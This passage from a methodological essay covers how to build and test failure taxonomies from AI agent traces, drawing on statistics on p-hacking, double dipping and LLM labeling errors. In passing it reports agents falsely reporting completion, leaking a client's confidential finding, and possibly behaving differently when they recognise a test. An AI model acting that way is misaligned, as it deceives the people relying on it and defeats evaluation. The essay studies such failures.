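Readers can also have evidence of a failure and not recognize it. A reviewing agent in the silent-failures study approved code that let users reach files outside the permitted folder, because it checked whether the code worked but not whether it was secure. The researchers could have missed failures too. They reviewed by hand only the 252 code samples that an automatic scanner or a risk score had flagged, so they would not have seen a weakness that neither tool looked for. A security specialist could check for such weaknesses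 by reading a random sample of the unflagged code.

Outcome scores can hide failures in the same way. In a negotiation over a service contract, two agents agreed on $24,000 in credits and passed all ten checks, but one had revealed a confidential finding about the cause of an outage to justify refusing part of the claim. A reader has to know what that agent's client wanted kept secret to see this as a failure.

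The hardest omission to detect would come from a model that behaved differently when it recognized a test. Failures that it showed only in real use would be missing from every test trace, however large the sample. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* used software to tag places where agents referred to being evaluated, so models sometimes show visible signs that they suspect a test. But the paper doesn't report whether the agents behaved differently in those runs, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Comparing failures in test runs with those in a random sample of real use would give better evidence, provided the tasks were similar.

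## Choices made after seeing the data, and the safeguards against them

When a team finds a new failure in its traces, it has to decide how broadly to define it and whether to merge it with one already on the list. The team usually makes these decisions while looking at the results they will affect. Psychologists and statisticians have studied this problem for years, and most of what they learned applies to failure taxonomies.

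### Flexible choices and hypotheses made to fit

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many defensible decisions in a study, such as when to stop collecting data, which cases to exclude and which measures to compare. In one of their experiments, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040). A song can't change a listener's age, but the researchers had left themselves enough choices to find an effect, even though they used ordinary methods and reported them truthfully.

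They also simulated experiments in which no effect existed. A researcher who could pick between two measures or their average found a statistically significant effect 9.5 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. When the researcher could also add participants if the first test found no significant effect, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions, the rate rose to 61 percent.

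People who build failure taxonomies have at least as much freedom. They choose which runs to read, what counts as a failure, when to merge or split categories, which label wins when two fit, how to prompt the annotator, and what score counts as a match. With two defensible options for each of these six choices, a project could produce 64 versions of its results. In Beesetty's study, a single choice, the order of two tests, determined which failure was the most common.

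A team doesn't have to try all 64 versions to have this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, pointed out that a researcher may run only one analysis but would have run a different one given different data. In their invented example, a study asks whether political context affects how well Democrats and Republicans do on a math test. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one test but chooses it based on the data. Gelman and Loken regretted using the word "fishing," because researchers who know they did not search for a result tend to assume that the warning doesn't apply to them.

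The same thing happens with the newsletter agent from the first section. Its skipped check could reasonably go under "false report of completion" or into its own category. An analyst might create the new category after seeing four such cases but not after seeing one, so the final list depends partly on which runs were in the sample.

Norbert Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) describes a related practice, "hypothesizing after the results are known," in which researchers present a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come first. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the harms that Kerr attributed to this practice. A short essay with the same title compares it to a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. Researchers building a taxonomy would be HARKing if they claimed to have "tested whether agents skip verification" when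 they had only noticed agents skipping it.

Most inductive studies state that their categories came from the data, so they aren't HARKing (presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been formed before). But they can still be double dipping, which means using the same dataset both to find a pattern and to test it, and disclosing this doesn't make the test valid.

### A difference between two models that isn't there

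Suppose a company gives models A and B the same 100 office errands. Either model might make any of 20 unusual errors, such as booking a meeting in the wrong time zone, and each error occurs independently in 5 percent of each model's runs. An analyst reads A's runs, picks the most frequent of the 20 errors, defines a category for it, and counts it in both models' runs.

By chance, some faults will occur more than five times in A's sample and others fewer. The most frequent one will occur 9.4 times on average. The choice of that fault doesn't depend on B's runs, so it will occur 5 times in them on average.

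| Average number of cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 runs of each model used to choose the category | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| 100 new runs of each model | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The analyst would report that A makes this mistake nearly twice as often as B, and the difference would probably vanish on new runs. Careful labeling wouldn't prevent the error. Two raters could agree on every case, because the cases are real and only the comparison is misleading. An ordinary significance test wouldn't correct it either, since the test is valid only if nobody chose the category by looking at the counts. If A really were worse, some of the gap would remain on new data, but it would usually be smaller than in the first sample.

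New data can't fix every problem of this kind. Suppose both models mishandle time zones, but A books the wrong hour while B books the right hour on the wrong day. A category defined from A's runs as "books the wrong hour" will make A look worse in every new sample, even if B confuses time zones just as often. To avoid this, the analyst should read runs from both models while building the categories, preferably without knowing which model produced which run.

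### LLM hacking

When a language model applies the codebook, the choice of model and prompt can also change the results. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Mistral labeled 37.1 percent of a set of texts as opposed to abortion when the prompt emphasized safety, and 53.9 percent when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The figure based on the reference labels was 67.5 percent. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models disagree, so the pattern of errors depends on which model does the labeling.

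*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. It used 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, given five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels.

The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

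| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall figure averages the first column with the sum of the next two, so hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels.

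These are the errors researchers would make if they picked a reasonable model and prompt without trying to influence the result. Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it. Of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, 94.4 percent showed a significant difference with at least one combination of model and prompt. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7 percent.

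The 31 percent doesn't mean that a third of published findings based on model labels are wrong. Errors were most common when results were close to the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.05), where a small change in the labels can move a result across it. The models are also old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer errors, although the gains in the study shrank as models got larger. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters reduced the Llama models' overall error by about 14 percentage points, but going from 8 to 70 billion reduced it by only 5.

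For failure taxonomies, the most useful finding may be that human agreement on a task did not predict how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. A high kappa between two people is therefore no reason to trust a model to apply the same codebook, as Beesetty's study showed for one category.

Baumann and colleagues also found that using only 100 human labels kept false differences to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when human and model labels were mixed without correction. But small human samples miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall error was about 20 percent. The team tested statistical corrections, including one by Egami and colleagues that uses a human-labeled sample to adjust for the model's bias. These corrections greatly reduced false differences but increased missed ones by up to 60 percentage points.

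### Whether the annotator follows the definitions

A fixed codebook is little help if the annotator ignores it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) swapped definitions between labels in three codebooks for political texts to test whether models would follow them. In a codebook for protests, for example, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally." A model that followed the codebook would then label marches as rallies.

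Averaged over ten rearrangements, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions in only 3 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the codebook, and kept the original pairing of names and meanings in 21 to 56 percent. Most of the remaining answers matched neither. Training the model on human labels improved its accuracy with the normal codebook, but mainly strengthened its tendency to keep the original pairing. Accuracy can therefore improve without the model relying any more on the definitions.

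Labeled examples in the prompt had a much stronger influence. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, the team swapped two definitions but left the examples under their old labels. Mistral scored 0.370 against the new definitions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the team relabeled the examples to match, the score rose to 0.739.

The test is artificial, because a real revision usually moves a category's boundary rather than swapping its meaning with another category's. The study also used fairly small open models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, followed the swapped definitions in about a quarter of cases on two codebooks and never on the third. Claude Sonnet 5 is much stronger, and it did change its labels when Beesetty gave it new instructions.

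Whenever a team revises a definition, it should check that the annotator applies the new one. If the team narrows "false report of completion" but keeps the name, the annotator may continue to label whatever the name suggests. The team can test for this by giving the annotator runs that fit only the old definition. It should also update any examples in the prompt, since old examples may influence the labels more than the new wording does.

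### Separate samples and a frozen codebook

The most direct protection against double dipping is to build the categories from one set of runs and count failures in another. Gelman and Loken recommend this two-stage approach and give an example from Nosek, Spies and Motyl, whose first experiment found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgment. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample, with a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the relationship disappeared (p = 0.59).

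AI researchers can often collect new data easily by running an agent again, whereas political scientists, as Gelman and Loken note, can't collect data on more wars. The new runs should use different tasks from the original ones, because repeating a familiar task may simply reproduce a failure the analyst has already seen.

If new runs are expensive, a team can split the existing ones, but this leaves fewer for building the categories and for testing. By the rule of three, halving the number of runs used to build the categories means a failure can be twice as common and still go unseen. The test set needs about 435 runs per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 10 and 5 percent.

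The definitions must also stay the same during the test. In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 170 failed agent runs, three annotators coded runs from customer-service tasks, cloud incidents and open-ended web tasks until new runs added no new kinds of failure. This produced nine categories for the "critical failure," the first failure from which the agent never recovers. The team then froze the definitions, recoded the earlier runs, and labeled 45 runs from other studies using only those definitions.

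Those 45 runs provide a better test of the categories than the 125 that shaped them. The published percentages account for 44 of the 45, so either all but one fit a category or the table has a small error. However, 30 of the runs fall into two broad categories: failure to follow instructions or a plan, and misinterpretation of a tool's output. An automated judge used the first as a catch-all in another part of the study, so that label may carry little information about a run. Some of the test runs also came from the same dataset as the open-ended web tasks, so the test material wasn't entirely new.

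The annotators measured the paper's agreement score, a mean kappa of 0.89, on 30 runs from the three original domains, not on these 45 runs. The study therefore shows that the annotators could apply the frozen categories to new settings, but not that they would agree with each other there.

The annotators took about 22 minutes to label each run, or 62.5 hours in total. At that pace, the 870 runs needed for the comparison above would take about 320 hours. A rater who checks for only one category would be faster, but the time required helps explain why teams use language models to label runs.

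Freezing a codebook also means keeping its mistakes until the next version. Because of criteria drift, raters will probably want to change some definitions during the test. They can record the problem, finish the count under the frozen wording, and revise the definition afterward. In the meantime, a "none of these" option lets them record new failures that don't fit the existing categories.

### Preregistering the test

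In preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect the data. For a taxonomy, the plan would specify the frozen codebook, the sample, the annotator and its prompt, and the comparison the team intends to make in the test stage. Gelman and Loken doubt that they could preregister most of their own research, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. This objection is weaker for a taxonomy because the team has finished exploring by the test stage.

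When the annotator is a language model, a preregistered plan offers less protection. The researcher could have tried 20 prompts on the same texts beforehand and registered the one that gave the desired result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register everything and then use the first suitable model released afterward. The plan must define "suitable" precisely, for instance by price or a minimum benchmark score.

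They tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they assumed was none. The second was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which happens half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the first question and 72.7 percent for the second. In the preregistered part of the study, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the first new model.

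Much of the 72.7 percent for the food question may reflect chance results that did not recur. The question used 100 pairs of days, and the team counted a false result whenever a model chose the second day at least 53 percent of the time. A model answering at random would reach that level about 31 percent of the time, so a second such model would fall short about 69 percent of the time. The protocol is still useful because researchers need protection from lucky results as well as manipulated ones, but this part of the experiment provides little evidence about whether a deliberately biased prompt would also work on the next model.

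Teams that study their own agents have a simpler option. They can commit to an annotator and prompt, publish the plan, and then count failures in next month's runs. Those runs don't exist when the plan is published, so nobody can adjust the prompt to suit them.

### Revision logs, independent coders and several codebooks

A revision log helps readers judge choices the team made before the test. It should record each change to a definition, the cases that prompted it, and any categories the team dropped. The log takes little time to keep, but readers have to trust that it is complete.

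Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, shows why the log should also cover the search for failures. Over nine rounds, AI agents checked the written instructions for a seven-part agent system and found 51 inconsistencies: 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 per round. Early rounds read each file separately, while later ones compared files, so the falling counts reflect both the repairs and the changing search. Readers can see this because Calboreanu published the history of the search.

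Calboreanu also sorted the 51 faults into seven categories alone, after seeing them, and describes this as a central limitation. Independent coders would help most if they had not written the definitions and did not know which model produced each run or which result the team expected. Such coders are hard to find for specialized systems.

Where several codebooks are defensible, a team can report its results under each, which statisticians call multiverse analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to investigate whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of color. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players of color) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). A reader who saw only one of those analyses would not know how much the estimate depended on the team's choices.

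For a taxonomy, some of these alternatives take very little work to try. If the team has kept every label that applies to each run, a short program can merge categories or change which label takes priority. A new definition takes more work because someone has to read the runs again. If model A fails more often than model B under every codebook, readers can be more confident in the comparison. Otherwise, the team should report that the ranking depends on the codebook.

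The team still has to choose which codebooks to include. The range will be too wide to be useful if some of them are implausible, and misleadingly narrow if they are nearly identical. The team may also overlook some of its own choices. Balaji and colleagues describe a study of AI data analysts in which a fixed list of analytic choices missed about a third of the 1,120 choices the researchers found.

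### Should coders have to agree?

Some qualitative researchers would object to much of this advice. Braun and Clarke treat interpretation as the method itself, so they don't expect two coders to reach the same reading, and they think a different second reading may add to the first. They also warn that agreement scores can favor shallow codes, because people agree most easily about surface features.

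Teams building failure taxonomies may change or drop codes just to raise agreement between raters. Suppose raters disagree about whether an agent "gave up too early." The team could raise its kappa by changing the definition to "stopped before step 20," but that would include agents that had finished quickly and exclude one that gave up at step 30. In Calboreanu's study, a check on 18 faults found a kappa of 0.80 for category but only 0.46 for severity. A team with such results might be tempted to drop severity to make the codebook look more reliable, but engineers need to know which faults are serious.

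The importance of agreement between coders depends on what the researchers claim. If they claim only that a behavior exists, one clear case is enough. A reader can check it by comparing the booking tool's error message with the agent's claim that it reserved the room. The case counts whether the analyst was looking for it or noticed it by accident, and a kappa would add little. More interpretive claims, such as that the agent was trying to please the user, need an argument, which readers may reasonably reject. Braun and Clarke's approach suits this interpretive work well.

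If researchers write that a behavior occurs in 12 percent of runs, or more often in A than in B, they are making a claim about runs they haven't read. That claim requires a definition that other people can apply in the same way, and a count from a sample that wasn't used to develop the definition. A claim about the cause needs a further test, such as fixing the supposed cause and rerunning the agent.

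A category with a low kappa can stay in the taxonomy if it describes something important. The researchers can define it, quote their clearest cases and some doubtful ones, and leave out its percentage until other raters can reproduce that figure.
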